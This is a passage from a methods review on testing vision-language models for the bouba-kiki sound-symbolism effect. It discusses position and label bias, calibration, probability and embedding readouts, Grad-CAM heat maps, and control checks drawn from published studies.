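Studies that asked for a choice found smaller and less uniform effects. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" to 71.0% of questions about left and right, although "left" was the correct answer to only 47.8%. In *EditReward* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the better of two images 55.28% of the time when it was on the left and 50.16% when it was on the right. If these were plain two-way choices, the formulas give about 0.11 for the effect of quality and 0.10 for the effect of position. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) found small effects of image order, whose direction varied by model.

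The same formula works for this version of the test if its variables are redefined. L is now the log-odds of choosing the spiky shape, x is +1 for "kiki" and −1 for "bouba", and o is +1 when the spiky shape is on the left. For each word, each shape should appear equally often on each side.

Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, used the same precaution with robot models, which answered by placing a cube on one of two pictures. They ran 1,720 questions with the pictures in both arrangements and note that guessing and a severe position bias both produce scores of about 50%. They class such scores as "no reliable usable knowledge", which is reasonable as a description of behaviour but doesn't show that the model lacks the information. OpenVLA scored between 48% and 51% on emotions, attributes, states and counting, yet simple classifiers trained on its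 internal activity predicted the correct side in about 69% of cases at the best layer.

### Letters and layout

Position bias and label bias are easy to confuse when the options have letters. Loakman and colleagues had LLaVA answer with A or B, while GPT-4 and Gemini gave the name itself. If A always marked the first name, LLaVA's apparent preference for the first position may have been a preference for the letter A. To separate the two, a researcher can add a term a·t to the formula, where t is +1 if the spiky word has the letter A and −1 if it has B. If the letters always follow the order of the list, o and t are identical and the researcher can estimate only the sum b + a. Testing both letter assignments with both orders and both images gives eight combinations, which are enough to estimate all four quantities separately.

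In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) asked models which of four descriptions matched a photograph, with the options labelled from A to D or from D to A. On the hardest bird questions, LLaVA-1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as A was correct, whether A came first or last. When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, the model favoured 1. Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed both letter and position bias. Its accuracy on aircraft questions of medium difficulty fell from 98.0% to 43.1% when the labels were reversed, while the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed close to 100%.

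Atabuzzaman and colleagues report that these biases grow as questions get harder, but a constant bias could produce the same pattern. With two options and b = 1, a model with strong evidence for the correct answer (s = 4) picks the first option in 52% of cases. With no evidence (s = 0), the same bias makes it pick the first option in 73%. New pseudowords offer at most a weak association, so a modest bias can decide most answers to questions about them.

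Other aspects of layout can still affect a model's answers when the options are swapped. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 48 equivalent formats while controlling for option order. They varied the labels (capital letters, small letters, numbers or Roman numerals), the punctuation after them and the separator between options. LLaVA-OV's accuracy on one benchmark differed by nearly 50 points between two formats.

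Tokenization is part of the cause. Some tokenizers merge the opening bracket and the letter in "(A)" into one token, so the separate token "A" that the model should output never appears in the prompt. Gemma-3, whose tokenizer keeps the letters separate in all 48 formats, varied least in accuracy. For a bouba-kiki test, the simplest approach is to ask for the name itself and repeat part of the test in a second layout.

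### Yes-or-no questions

Asking "Is this shape a kiki?" avoids a list of names but introduces a bias toward "yes" or "no". *VaPR* (2025) found that versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" too often. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models given only text answered "no" too often in English, German and Polish. Researchers therefore have to measure the direction of the bias for each model and format.

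*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses two measures from signal detection theory for this purpose. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, models had to decide whether two photographs showed the same animal. With H as the share of "yes" answers when "yes" is correct, and F as the share when it is wrong,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the model can't tell the two cases apart, and a negative c means that it favours "yes".

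Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether a shape is a kiki for 90% of spiky shapes and 80% of round ones. It would score 90% on a test with only spiky shapes. With both shapes, its average accuracy is 55%, d′ is 0.44 and c is −1.06. A model with the same d′ and no preference for "yes" would score about 59%, so yes-bias hides part of the effect, just as position bias does.

A model's "yes" can reflect its verdict, a bias toward the word itself or the word's place in the list of answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied these three factors independently in 1.35 million trials with ten models, using text-only moral dilemmas, and found that the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer. In a bouba-kiki test, the researcher can ask about both names for both shapes and alternate between "yes or no" and "no or yes". Opposite questions,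 like those in VI-Probe, serve the same purpose.

D doesn't work for illusions where "yes" is the human-like answer to both the normal and the reversed image. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on control images from the share on the illusions:

Δ = p(illusion answer | normal or reversed image) − p(illusion answer | control image)

A model that says "yes, it moves" to every image has a Δ of 0.

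### Answers that never change

Log-odds become unreliable when a model almost always gives the same answer. If it picks the first word in 50 of 50 cases, the log-odds are infinite. A common correction, also used in the animal study, replaces the share x / n with (x + 0.5) / (n + 1). The log-odds are then 4.6 for 50 out of 50 but 6.9 for 500 out of 500, so the estimate depends on how many questions the researcher asked. If one of the 50 answers were different, the estimate would fall from 4.6 to 3.5.

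A large association can go unnoticed under these conditions. An association of s = 2 would give 88% congruent answers without any bias. With a position bias of b = 6, the model chooses the congruent word in only 1.8% of cases when that word comes second, and there is a 40% chance that it never does so in 50 such questions. If the system always outputs the most probable token instead of sampling one, it never chooses the congruent word in second place, however many times the question is repeated.

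A score of exactly 50% from a model that always picks the first word should therefore count as a failed measurement. The researcher can read the probabilities of both words, if the provider supplies them, or look for a layout with less bias. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable tokens more frequent, can also help. A temperature of 3 divides all the log-odds by 3. In the example, the model would then pick the congruent word 21% of the time when it is second and 94% of the time when it is first, so the association would be measurable. However, some commercial reasoning models don't accept this setting.

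### Calibration

The main alternatives to counterbalancing come from work on text models. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, which replaces the content of a question with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and measures the probability of each answer. It then rescales the probabilities so that the meaningless input favours no answer. For a VLM, the equivalent input is a blank image. If x is 0 for a blank image, its log-odds are l + b·o. Subtracting these from the log-odds for a spiky image, with the answers in the same order, leaves s.

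This works only if the biases are the same for a blank image as for a drawing. A model may treat a blank image as a mistake and respond unusually, so the half-curved, half-straight control outline is probably a safer baseline.

Zheng and colleagues found that the option letters are a main cause of bias in multiple-choice questions. As *Bits or permutations?* (2026) explains, their method, PriDe, splits a prediction into a part due to the options' content and a part due to their labels. It estimates the label part by reordering the options in a small sample of questions, then removes it from predictions on the remaining questions. This saves a lot of computation when there are many options. With two names there are only two orders, so a researcher can easily test both for every picture and need not assume that the bias is the same across pictures.

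Atabuzzaman and colleagues adapted calibration to VLMs. They estimated each letter's advantage from empty questions and a tenth of the real ones, then subtracted it from the model's scores, subtracting more when the model was less certain. LLaVA-1.5-13B gained 21.3 points on dog questions of medium difficulty, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B never gained more than 2. But with the default settings, the correction can change the log-odds between two options by at most 0.88, so it could not remove a position bias of 3.

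*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes AnyJev, which combines calibration with rearrangement by removing the label preference and averaging log-probabilities over all rotations of the option list. In two tasks with 20 options, the share of answers that changed when the options were reordered fell from 33% to 14% in one and 18% in the other. *GYROval* (2026) reports that telling a model the order is random, or asking it to reason step by step, doesn't eliminate the bias. For models that return only text, it recommends rearranging the options.

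### Order effects in recent models

Order still affects current models, though much less in the strongest ones. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models that accept images and text, asking each question in six orders and counting the questions whose answer changed at least once. Rearranging the answer options changed the answer on 9% of questions for ChatGPT 5.5, 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 79% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model. These figures appear to come from text questions. On mathematics problems with pictures, the answer changed on 29% of questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash.

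Some answers change even when the order doesn't, which Paruchuri and colleagues measured by repeating the same order six times. In a medical task with several images, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer changed for 3% of questions under repetition and 10% when the images were reordered. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 10% and 14%, so most of its apparent order effect may have been random variation. The share of questions whose answer changes also depends on how many orders are tested, because each additional order gives the answer another chance to change.

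Accuracy is a poor measure of order effects. *VMMU* (2025) found that shuffling the options changed the accuracy of VLMs by only 0.33 points and concluded that order had little influence. But accuracy stays the same if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In *Seeing Is Locating*, open models classified photographs with the labels in three different orders, and their accuracy typically varied by less than half a point. Yet the two general-purpose models gave the same label in all three orders for only 55% and 57% of the photographs. Four models trained specifically to choose from lists did so for 66–80%.

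A changed answer does not necessarily indicate position bias either. *Bits or permutations?* shows that, in a balanced design, the unevenness in how often a model chooses each letter is the product of how many answers change with the order and how strongly those answers favour particular letters. If a bouba-kiki model changes its answer for 20 pictures and picks the first name in both orders for all 20, it has a position bias. If it picks the first name for ten of them and the second name for the other ten, b is close to 0 on average, and the model is probably near the boundary between the two names for these pictures.

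Swapping images also changes the meaning of any question or answer that refers to an image by its position. Paruchuri and colleagues had to exclude 52 of the 70 questions in one set for this reason. In a test with two shapes, "the left one" refers to a different shape after the swap, so the researcher has to work out which shape each answer refers to before scoring whether it is congruent.

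## Reading the preference from text, probabilities, embeddings and heat maps

Swapping the options and reversing the image removes fixed response biases from a score, but the researcher still has to decide what to record. The table lists four readouts, and using different ones has led researchers to opposite conclusions about the bouba-kiki effect in CLIP.

| Readout | What the researcher records | Access needed | Main assumption |
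|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | The name or shape in the model's reply | Any chat model | The model can express its preference in an answer to this question |
| Option probabilities | The probability of each name as the next piece of text | Open models, and commercial ones whose provider supplies token probabilities | Differences in probability come from the picture |
| Vector similarity | The cosine between an image vector and a text vector, or between two text vectors | CLIP and similar encoders | The vectors chosen for comparison represent shape |
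| Grad-CAM heat map | The image regions that raise the match with a label | Models with open weights | The hotter shape is the one that fits the label better |

### Written answers and option probabilities

The written answer works with every chat model and comes closest to what human participants give. Its drawback is that it keeps only the winning option. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the two names, with the rest going to other openings such as "I would say":

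| Drawing | "kiki" | "bouba" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiky | 6% | 2% | 3 to 1 |
| Round | 3% | 2% | 1.5 to 1 |

If the researcher records only the more probable name, the result is "kiki" for both drawings, and the model seems to have no association. But the ratio of the probability of "kiki" to that of the other name is twice as high for the spiky drawing as for the other drawing, an association of s = 0.35 in the notation of the previous section. Sampled answers would also show the association, with "kiki" in 75% of answers for the spiky drawing and 60% for the other, but the researcher would need about 76 answers per drawing for that gap to reach two standard errors.

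Comparing the same two names across two drawings also corrects for the length of the names. A name that splits into three tokens usually gets a lower probability than one that splits into two, but this disadvantage is the same for both drawings and cancels out. Models that reason in writing before they answer are harder to measure this way, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model states it. The researcher then has to sample many complete replies.

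A written answer can reveal little about a model's preference, as a test of GPT-4o by Verhoef and colleagues shows. They asked it to make up a two-syllable name for each of 34 drawings from a set of sharp and round syllables. A safety filter rejected one drawing, and GPT-4o answered "nohmoh" for 25 of the other 33, of which 12 were jagged and 13 curved. To work around this repeated answer, they asked for one name from the sharp syllables alone and another from the round ones, and compared the two names' probabilities. The shape of the drawing still made no significant difference.

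A number that a model generates as text is also a written answer, even when it looks like a probability. In a Leiden master's thesis, *Extending Cross-Modal Association Research*, Kras (2025) asked two open chat models to rate from 0 to 100 how well a pseudoword fitted a drawing. Molmo rated congruent pairs slightly higher than incongruent ones (69.4 against 67.0), while Llama 3.2 rated them almost the same (38.0 against 38.1).

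Reading the probabilities does not remove the effect of asking a question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six text models on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. To test whether a model has learned English agreement, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. The second method requires the model to report on its knowledge as well as have it, which Hu and Levy call a metalinguistic judgement. They read probabilities in both cases, so they compared continuing a phrase with answering a question about it.

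The direct method generally did at least as well as the questions. The two methods agreed less when the task and prompt were less like plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a failure on such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. They also found that choosing between two nearly identical sentences revealed more than judging one sentence alone, which is a reason to ask "kiki or bouba?" rather than "Is this a kiki?".

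By this standard, "Which name suits this shape better?" is a metalinguistic question, whichever output the researcher measures. The direct version is to show the model the drawing and compare the probabilities it assigns to "The label for this image is kiki" and "The label for this image is bouba".

Hu and Levy's argument applies only partly to sound symbolism. In word prediction, the model's own probabilities are the right answer by definition, but no measure of sound symbolism is correct by definition, and people in these experiments also answer questions. The six models Hu and Levy tested, from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, were also much worse at following instructions than current ones. Still, a researcher should try the caption version before reporting that a model has no association. Providers may not supply the probabilities this requires. Two days before a conference accepted Hu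 and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped supplying probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of the last models that had offered them.

### A scale from "sharp" to "round"

CLIP's vectors allow a test without any question or choice. Alper and Averbuch-Elor applied it to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and to the image generator Stable Diffusion:

1. They put ten sharp adjectives, such as "spiky", "jagged" and "hard", and ten round ones, such as "circular", "soft" and "chubby", into the caption "a 3D rendering of a … object". CLIP's text encoder turned each caption into a vector, which they scaled to length 1.
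2. They subtracted the sum of the round vectors from the sum of the sharp ones. The result is an axis that points from "round" to "sharp".
3. They obtained a vector for each of their 648 pseudowords. For CLIP, this was the text vector of a similar caption. For Stable Diffusion, they generated several images from the caption and averaged the vectors that CLIP's image encoder gave them.
4. They took the cosine between each pseudoword's vector and the axis as its score.

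If the model has the association, words like "kitaki" should score higher than words like "bodubo". The researchers measured this with the AUC, the share of all sharp-round pseudoword pairs in which the sharp one scores higher. They also reversed the procedure, building an axis from the pseudowords and using it to sort the 20 adjectives.

| Measure | CLIP | Stable Diffusion | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
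| Pseudowords sorted by the adjective axis (AUC) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Adjectives sorted by the pseudoword axis (AUC) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Rank of "kiki" minus rank of "bouba", in percentile points | 52 | 80 | 0 |

The second row is weaker evidence than it appears, because ten sharp and ten round adjectives make only 100 pairs. Still, about 98 of them are in the right order, and the letters in the adjectives can't fully explain this. "Jagged" and "rugged" contain g and d, which belong to the round class, while "soft" and "fat" contain letters from the sharp class.

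Alper and Averbuch-Elor's ranking of about 5,500 English nouns along the pseudoword axis suggests that spelling does play a part in CLIP. For Stable Diffusion, the sharp end included "triangle", "hexagon" and "shard", and the round end included "butterball" and "yolk". For CLIP, the sharp end included "prefix", "talkativeness", "asker", "task" and "exit". These words don't refer to sharp shapes, but they contain letters that define the sharp pseudowords, such as t, k, s and x.

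Alper and Averbuch-Elor also tested whether people could see the difference in Stable Diffusion's images. When 100 participants matched "kiki" and "bouba" to images generated from those words, 73% of answers were correct. With random pseudowords and 75 participants, 55% were correct. A regression that allowed for differences between participants and questions estimated higher success rates of 89% and 78%. Both effects were significant, but the raw 55% means that the difference is hard to see for most pseudowords.

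### The same method in Japanese

In *Investigating Iconicity in Vision-and-Language Models*, Iida and Funakura (2024) repeated the procedure with Japanese versions of both models. The adjective axis sorted the pseudowords with an AUC of 0.43 for CLIP and 0.51 for Stable Diffusion, so it did no better than chance. The pseudoword axis sorted the adjectives with an AUC of 0.69 for CLIP and 0.37 for Stable Diffusion.

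Iida and Funakura's main explanation is that the models learned Japanese sound symbolism, which doesn't match the classes Alper and Averbuch-Elor used. The consonants p and s scored as round and g as sharp. Japanese has many ideophones, words that depict a sensation through their sound. Several with p describe fat or puffy things (*pocha-pocha*, "chubby"), and several with g describe rough ones (*giza-giza*, "serrated"). If this explanation is right, the Japanese models link spelling to meaning, and the test failed because it was based on the English pattern. However, Iida and Funakura proposed it after seeing the results, and Japanese speakers strongly show the ordinary bouba-kiki effect.

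The problem may also lie in the axis. Iida and Funakura report that the summed vectors of the round and sharp adjectives had a cosine of 0.98 in Japanese and about 0.93 in English. If the two sums are equally long, their difference is only 20% as long as either one in Japanese and 37% as long in English. The method may still work, because all the captions share the same frame, which the subtraction is meant to remove.

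But the subtraction removes the frame only if both lists have the same number of words. Iida and Funakura list ten round adjectives and eight sharp ones, and define the axis as the sum of the round vectors minus the sum of the sharp ones. If the vectors are otherwise comparable, 55% of the axis's squared length comes from what all the captions share. A pseudoword could then score as "round" because its caption is typical. Using averages instead of sums would correct this, and until someone does, the Japanese result is weak evidence against the English one.

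### Matching names to drawings

Alper and Averbuch-Elor's test of CLIP compares text only with text. Verhoef and colleagues gave models a drawing and computed how well each possible label matched it. They tested CLIP, GPT-4o, ViLT and BLIP2 with 17 pairs of drawings. For CLIP, they measured the match with the same kind of cosine similarity used for the axis, but one of the two vectors came from a picture.

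With single syllables as labels, the researchers first counted only the best match for each drawing. CLIP and GPT-4o chose syllables with m, n or l significantly more often for curved drawings than for jagged ones, and the same was true of syllables with rounded vowels. ViLT and BLIP2 showed no such pattern. The researchers then analysed the probabilities of all the syllables, which they could do for every model except GPT-4o, and none of those models showed a significant effect in the expected direction.

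For CLIP, the two analyses disagree less than this suggests. The effect of shape on the consonant in the best match was 1.79 in log-odds, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 3.86, which barely excludes zero. In the full set of probabilities, the differences went in the expected direction but were not statistically significant. Both results are what one would expect from a weak association measured with 34 drawings.

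People show only a weak effect in this kind of task too. In *Collaborative meaning-making*, a dissertation that includes the same study, Kouwenhoven (2025) reports that participants in Nielsen and Rendall's naming experiment used m, n or l in 52.4% of syllables for curved shapes and 45.1% for jagged ones. That difference is 0.29 in log-odds, well within CLIP's interval and far below GPT-4o's estimate of 3.51. In this one analysis, the two models showed at least as strong an effect as people, although their results look poor next to the 95% figure from popular accounts.

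Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tested CLIP more thoroughly. They used one version with a ResNet image encoder, which applies small filters across the image, and one with a vision transformer (ViT), which works on patches. They kept the 17 pairs of drawings and put each label into ten captions, half using it as a noun ("This is a …") and half as an adjective ("This drawing is …"). The labels were the classic words bouba, kiki, maluma and takete, the two large sets of pseudowords from earlier studies, and the 20 English adjectives as a baseline. A pair counted as congruent only if the best label was right for both drawings.

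With real adjectives, about 80% of pairs were congruent, but results with pseudowords were mostly at chance. A few combinations did better, such as the ViT with two-syllable pseudowords in the caption "This drawing is …". But two models, ten captions and three sets of pseudowords make 60 combinations, and one or two of these would rise above a 95% interval by luck.

The models mostly chose the same few labels, whatever the drawing. Kouwenhoven and colleagues take this as further evidence that no association influences the choice. But this label bias can also hide an association. Verhoef's analysis of all the probabilities is less affected by the bias because it measures whether a label's probability changes with the drawing.

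The baseline of 80% also limits what the test can detect. If the two drawings in a pair are equally hard and errors are independent, a score of 80% on pairs corresponds to about 89% on single drawings, or 2.1 in log-odds. An association one tenth as strong would give scores of 55% on single drawings and 31% on pairs. With 17 pairs, the difference between 31% and the 25% expected by chance is about one pair. The experiment therefore rules out an association nearly as strong as the one for real adjectives, but not a weak one.

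Plots of the vectors show that CLIP's text encoder separates sharp from round pseudowords and its image encoder separates jagged from curved drawings. CLIP's difficulty seems to be connecting the two. *Hearing Like Humans?* reports a similar pattern in open-weight speech models, which fail specifically when they have to combine sound and image.

### Heat maps

Grad-CAM shows which parts of an image raise a particular score, here the cosine similarity s between the image and a label. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces a set of feature maps. Each map Aₖ is a small grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned feature is present at each place. Grad-CAM computes how much s would change if each of these numbers changed slightly, and averages the results over the grid to give the map a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

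heat = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ)

Enlarged to the size of the image, this grid becomes the heat map. For a ViT, the method uses the last attention block instead.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues used heat maps to imitate Ćwiek's experiment. They placed the curved and jagged drawings side by side in one image, computed a heat map for "kiki" and counted the half with more total heat as the model's choice. They did the same for "bouba", "maluma" and "takete". Neither version of CLIP got both words of a pair right reliably more often than the 25% expected by chance, and both did much worse than Ćwiek's English speakers. Although these are the most widely discussed words in the field, the heat maps showed no sign of recall either.

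The two versions gave different results on the larger word sets. In the ResNet, the round shape tended to be hotter for every kind of word, including the sharp adjectives. Since the readout failed even on words whose meaning the model has learned, its result for pseudowords is weak evidence. In the ViT, the matching shape was reliably hotter for adjectives, but the results for pseudowords were at chance, which is better evidence against an association.

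Total heat is a rough measure of which shape a model chose. After the two drawings were swapped, the same shape remained hotter in 77.0% of cases for the ResNet and 73.5% for the ViT, so position alone changed about a quarter of the choices. Setting negative values to zero also discards some evidence, because a round shape that lowers the match with "kiki" does not show up in the map.

The heat maps often highlighted the centre of a shape or the background, and seldom corners or curves. Kouwenhoven and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP does not use the relevant features. They may be right, but the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 has a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, which is too coarse to trace an outline. ViTs are also known to store general information in background patches, so heat there may have nothing to do with the label.

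For CLIP, a researcher can measure the preference more simply, without gradients, by computing the similarity of "kiki" to each drawing separately and comparing the two values. Heat maps are more useful for checking whether a model that makes congruent choices bases them on the shapes.

### How CLIP can pass one test and fail the other

Kouwenhoven and colleagues accept that the axis reveals a real link between word forms and the ideas of roundness and jaggedness, but object that the link may exist only among words. Half of the round adjectives ("soft", "fat", "chubby", "plush" and "plump") describe softness or fatness more than outline. Suppose CLIP's text encoder has learned that words spelled like "bodubo" tend to mean soft things, and nothing about the outline of those things. The table gives invented differences between the sharp and round members of each group along two directions in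 CLIP's space, outline and hardness.

| Difference, sharp minus round | Outline | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Pseudowords | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drawings | 0.3 | 0 |

Each test multiplies two rows entry by entry and adds the products. Adjectives and pseudowords give 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the axis separates "kitaki" from "bodubo". Adjectives and drawings give 0.24, so CLIP matches "spiky" to the jagged drawing. Pseudowords and drawings give 0, so CLIP matches "kitaki" to a drawing only at chance. All three results agree with the published ones and are consistent with each other. In this example, the pseudowords have a learned meaning, but it doesn't help CLIP choose between two line drawings.

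This explanation works less well for Stable Diffusion, where the pseudowords affected the generated images. If their spelling carried no visual information, images generated from "kitaki" could not differ from those generated from "bodubo". Some of the difference may come from softness and texture, which the axis also measures. Some comes from resemblance to real words, as when "hexahe" produced something like a hexagon and "donudo" a doughnut, but this is still a learned link between spelling and appearance.

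Alper and Averbuch-Elor also report that the bouba-kiki experiment is poorly represented in LAION, the collection of captioned images used to train their models, and that Stable Diffusion produced nothing coherent when prompted with a reference to it. Recall is therefore an unlikely explanation. The result also held with other captions and models, and with prompts in Finnish, Indonesian, Hungarian and Lithuanian. Text-only encoders gave mixed results, which suggests that training on captioned images may contribute. Alper and Averbuch-Elor do not claim that the models understand sounds, and they leave open whether the models have simply memorised links between letters and shapes.

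The two sides also tested different models under the name CLIP. The text encoder that Alper and Averbuch-Elor used has 340 million parameters, more than twice as many as the whole CLIP model in Verhoef's study, which has about 151 million. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the size or training of the models. To find out, a researcher could take a single version of CLIP, compute the axis scores, and then compute for every pair of pseudowords and every pair of drawings

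[s(kitaki, jagged) − s(kitaki, curved)] − [s(bodubo, jagged) − s(bodubo, curved)]

where s is again the cosine similarity. A favourite label or a generally preferred drawing cancels out of this difference. If it averages zero while the axis still separates the words, the link exists only among words. If it is small but reliably positive, CLIP has a weak association that counting the best labels failed to detect.

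## Checking that a failure lies in the association

Suppose a chat model scores 50% on new pseudowords, even with balanced options and a suitable readout. It may lack the association, but it may also have failed to see the outline, understand the question or give a usable answer. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used real adjectives to check for such problems in CLIP, and chat models allow several more checks:

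- *An obvious question of the same form.* The researcher shows a photograph of a dog and asks, "Which name suits this animal better, 'dog' or 'cat'?"
- *The shape alone.* The model rates how pointed the shape is from 1 to 7.
- *Real adjectives.* The model chooses whether "jagged" or "curved" suits the drawing better.
- *A verbal description.* The researcher replaces the drawing with "a shape with a jagged outline" and asks for a choice between two new names.
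- *No image.* The researcher asks the usual question without a drawing, which reveals any preference for one name or position.

Each check, like any added question, needs its own conversation. The table shows how to interpret the first four checks when a model has failed with new names and drawings.

| Obvious question | Shape rating | Adjectives | Description | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
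| Fails | Any result | Any result | Any result | The model misunderstands the question or can't answer in this format |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | It doesn't see the outline well enough |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | Any result | It sees the outline but can't match drawings to words in this kind of question |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | It links the names to the idea of jaggedness, but doesn't apply this link to drawings |
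| Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | The association is absent or too weak to detect |

The checks are easier than the main test, so even a model that fails only with new names may have a weak association. A model could also match "kiki" to "spiky" by spelling alone, because both letters of "kiki" occur in "spiky". Using "jagged" in the description instead avoids this problem.

Asking for a rating is a safer way to check what a model sees than asking for a free description, because many new shapes have no name. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models which of four shapes matched one in another image. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99.7% of the time with common shapes such as stars, but only 57.1% with random squiggles. When it reasoned in words first, its score on the squiggles fell to 37.7%. Comparing its internal features identified the right squiggle 86.1% of the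 time, so the model had registered more than its answers showed. Illusion experiments need a different check, such as the real 10% difference that Watanabe added to some control images.

### Task demands

Developmental psychologists have long faced the same problem, because a child may fail a test by misunderstanding the question or forgetting part of it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for this problem in 13 open text models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding version of four tasks. For number patterns and trick questions, the models had to write the answer in the more demanding version, while in the other the researchers compared the probabilities of given answers. For word prediction and grammar, like Hu and Levy, they compared asking a question with reading the probabilities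 directly.

Models generally scored better on the less demanding versions, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. This relation with size was statistically significant for every task except the trick questions, although one model family, Pythia, hardly showed it. Hu and Frank also followed one model through training, and the less demanding versions revealed its abilities earlier. So if a small model fails a bouba-kiki test that a large one passes, the small model may have the same association but more trouble with the question. None of the 13 models had the instruction training that chat models receive, so the gap may be smaller in chat models of the same size.

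Making a task less demanding can also give away part of the answer. One of the trick questions says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the less demanding version, Hu and Frank compared only the probabilities of the correct and tempting answers. Small models slightly favoured the correct one, but they gave much more probability to other, unusual answers. This is weak evidence of a hidden ability to reason. Hu and Frank also note that providing a set of answer options can have its own effects.

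Familiar words among the options may have a similar effect. Chen, Loca and colleagues (*Pseudowords as probes*, 2026) gave five text models two Italian tests, each with two prompts. When the models chose which of two pseudowords was closer in meaning to a real word, only one of the ten results agreed with people's choices reliably more often than chance. Five of the ten did when the models chose which of two real words was closer in meaning to a pseudoword. The tests used different items, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that can choose between "jagged" and "curved" as the meaning of "kitaki" may not be able to choose between "kitaki" and "bodubo" as the name for a drawing.

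### Replacing the image with text

A verbal description can supply the whole answer. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, gave two models with 8 billion parameters altered pictures from Vo and colleagues' study, such as a pig with an extra leg. The models counted correctly in 4.2% and 7.8% of cases. When given a sentence stating the count instead of the picture, both scored 100%. These perfect scores show that the models could interpret the question and answer in the right format, but not that they could count.

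Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, used a more informative set of descriptions. In a task about counting objects of one colour, a complete description listed every object's colour, shape and position without giving the count. A partial description left out the colours, and an unrelated text had the same number of tokens. The researchers then blocked the model's access to the image while it wrote its answer. Accuracy held up with the complete description but fell with the other two, so the difference came from the complete description's content rather than its length.

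For bouba-kiki, a complete description could be "a black shape with a jagged outline" and a partial one "a black shape on a white background". The partial description is the same for both shapes, so a model's answers to it can only reflect a preference between the names.

The model can also write the description itself, which avoids hints from the researcher. In *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026), four models described images before they saw the question and then answered from the description alone. Their accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower on average than with the image. The description should come from a separate conversation. *VRIQ* (2026) asked for a description, reasoning and an answer in one reply, and warns that a model may have begun to work out the answer before writing the description. The paper therefore treats its results as signs of where an error arose, not as proof of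 its cause.

A model can also detect a feature without using it in its answer. Ding and colleagues asked models to draw a box around each leg or other part in the original and the altered picture. When Qwen3-VL-8B drew different numbers of boxes on the two pictures, its answers to the counting question differed in only 10.9% of cases. This rose to 60.9% when the researchers put the model's own boxes in the prompt before the question. A model may likewise compare the lines of an altered Müller-Lyer figure correctly in one conversation and give the textbook answer in another.

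### Removing the image

On ordinary benchmarks, models can answer many questions without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks without the images. Models also often described the missing images in detail without expressing doubt. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image for 46% of the questions.

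A model should score 50% on a balanced bouba-kiki test when the drawings are removed, because the prompts for spiky and round shapes are then identical. A clearly different score suggests a mistake in the design, such as a file name that reveals the shape. The researcher should also confirm that every image reached the model, since a model may answer as usual even when an upload fails.

The prompt for this control should not mention that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without the images. Its accuracy was lower on all three when they told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they asked the questions without this notice. A researcher who uses such a notice may therefore underestimate how much the model can get from the text.

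A model may change its answer when the image is removed even if it never used the feature under study. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, replacing altered pictures with a grey image changed 94.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers. Yet the model gave the usual count for 75.9% of the altered pictures and for only 16.6% when there was no image. The picture of a pig had prompted the model to recall the memorised number of legs, so removing the picture removed the cue for recall. Replacing a Müller-Lyer figure with a blank image has the same drawback, because it removes both the arrowheads and the model's chance to recognise the illusion. A reversed image keeps the figure recognisable and changes only the direction of the expected effect.

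### Hearing, seeing and matching

*Hearing Like Humans?* splits the bouba-kiki task into judging sounds, judging shapes and matching the two. Four of the eight models accepted both sound and images, so they could do all three. The others accepted only sound.

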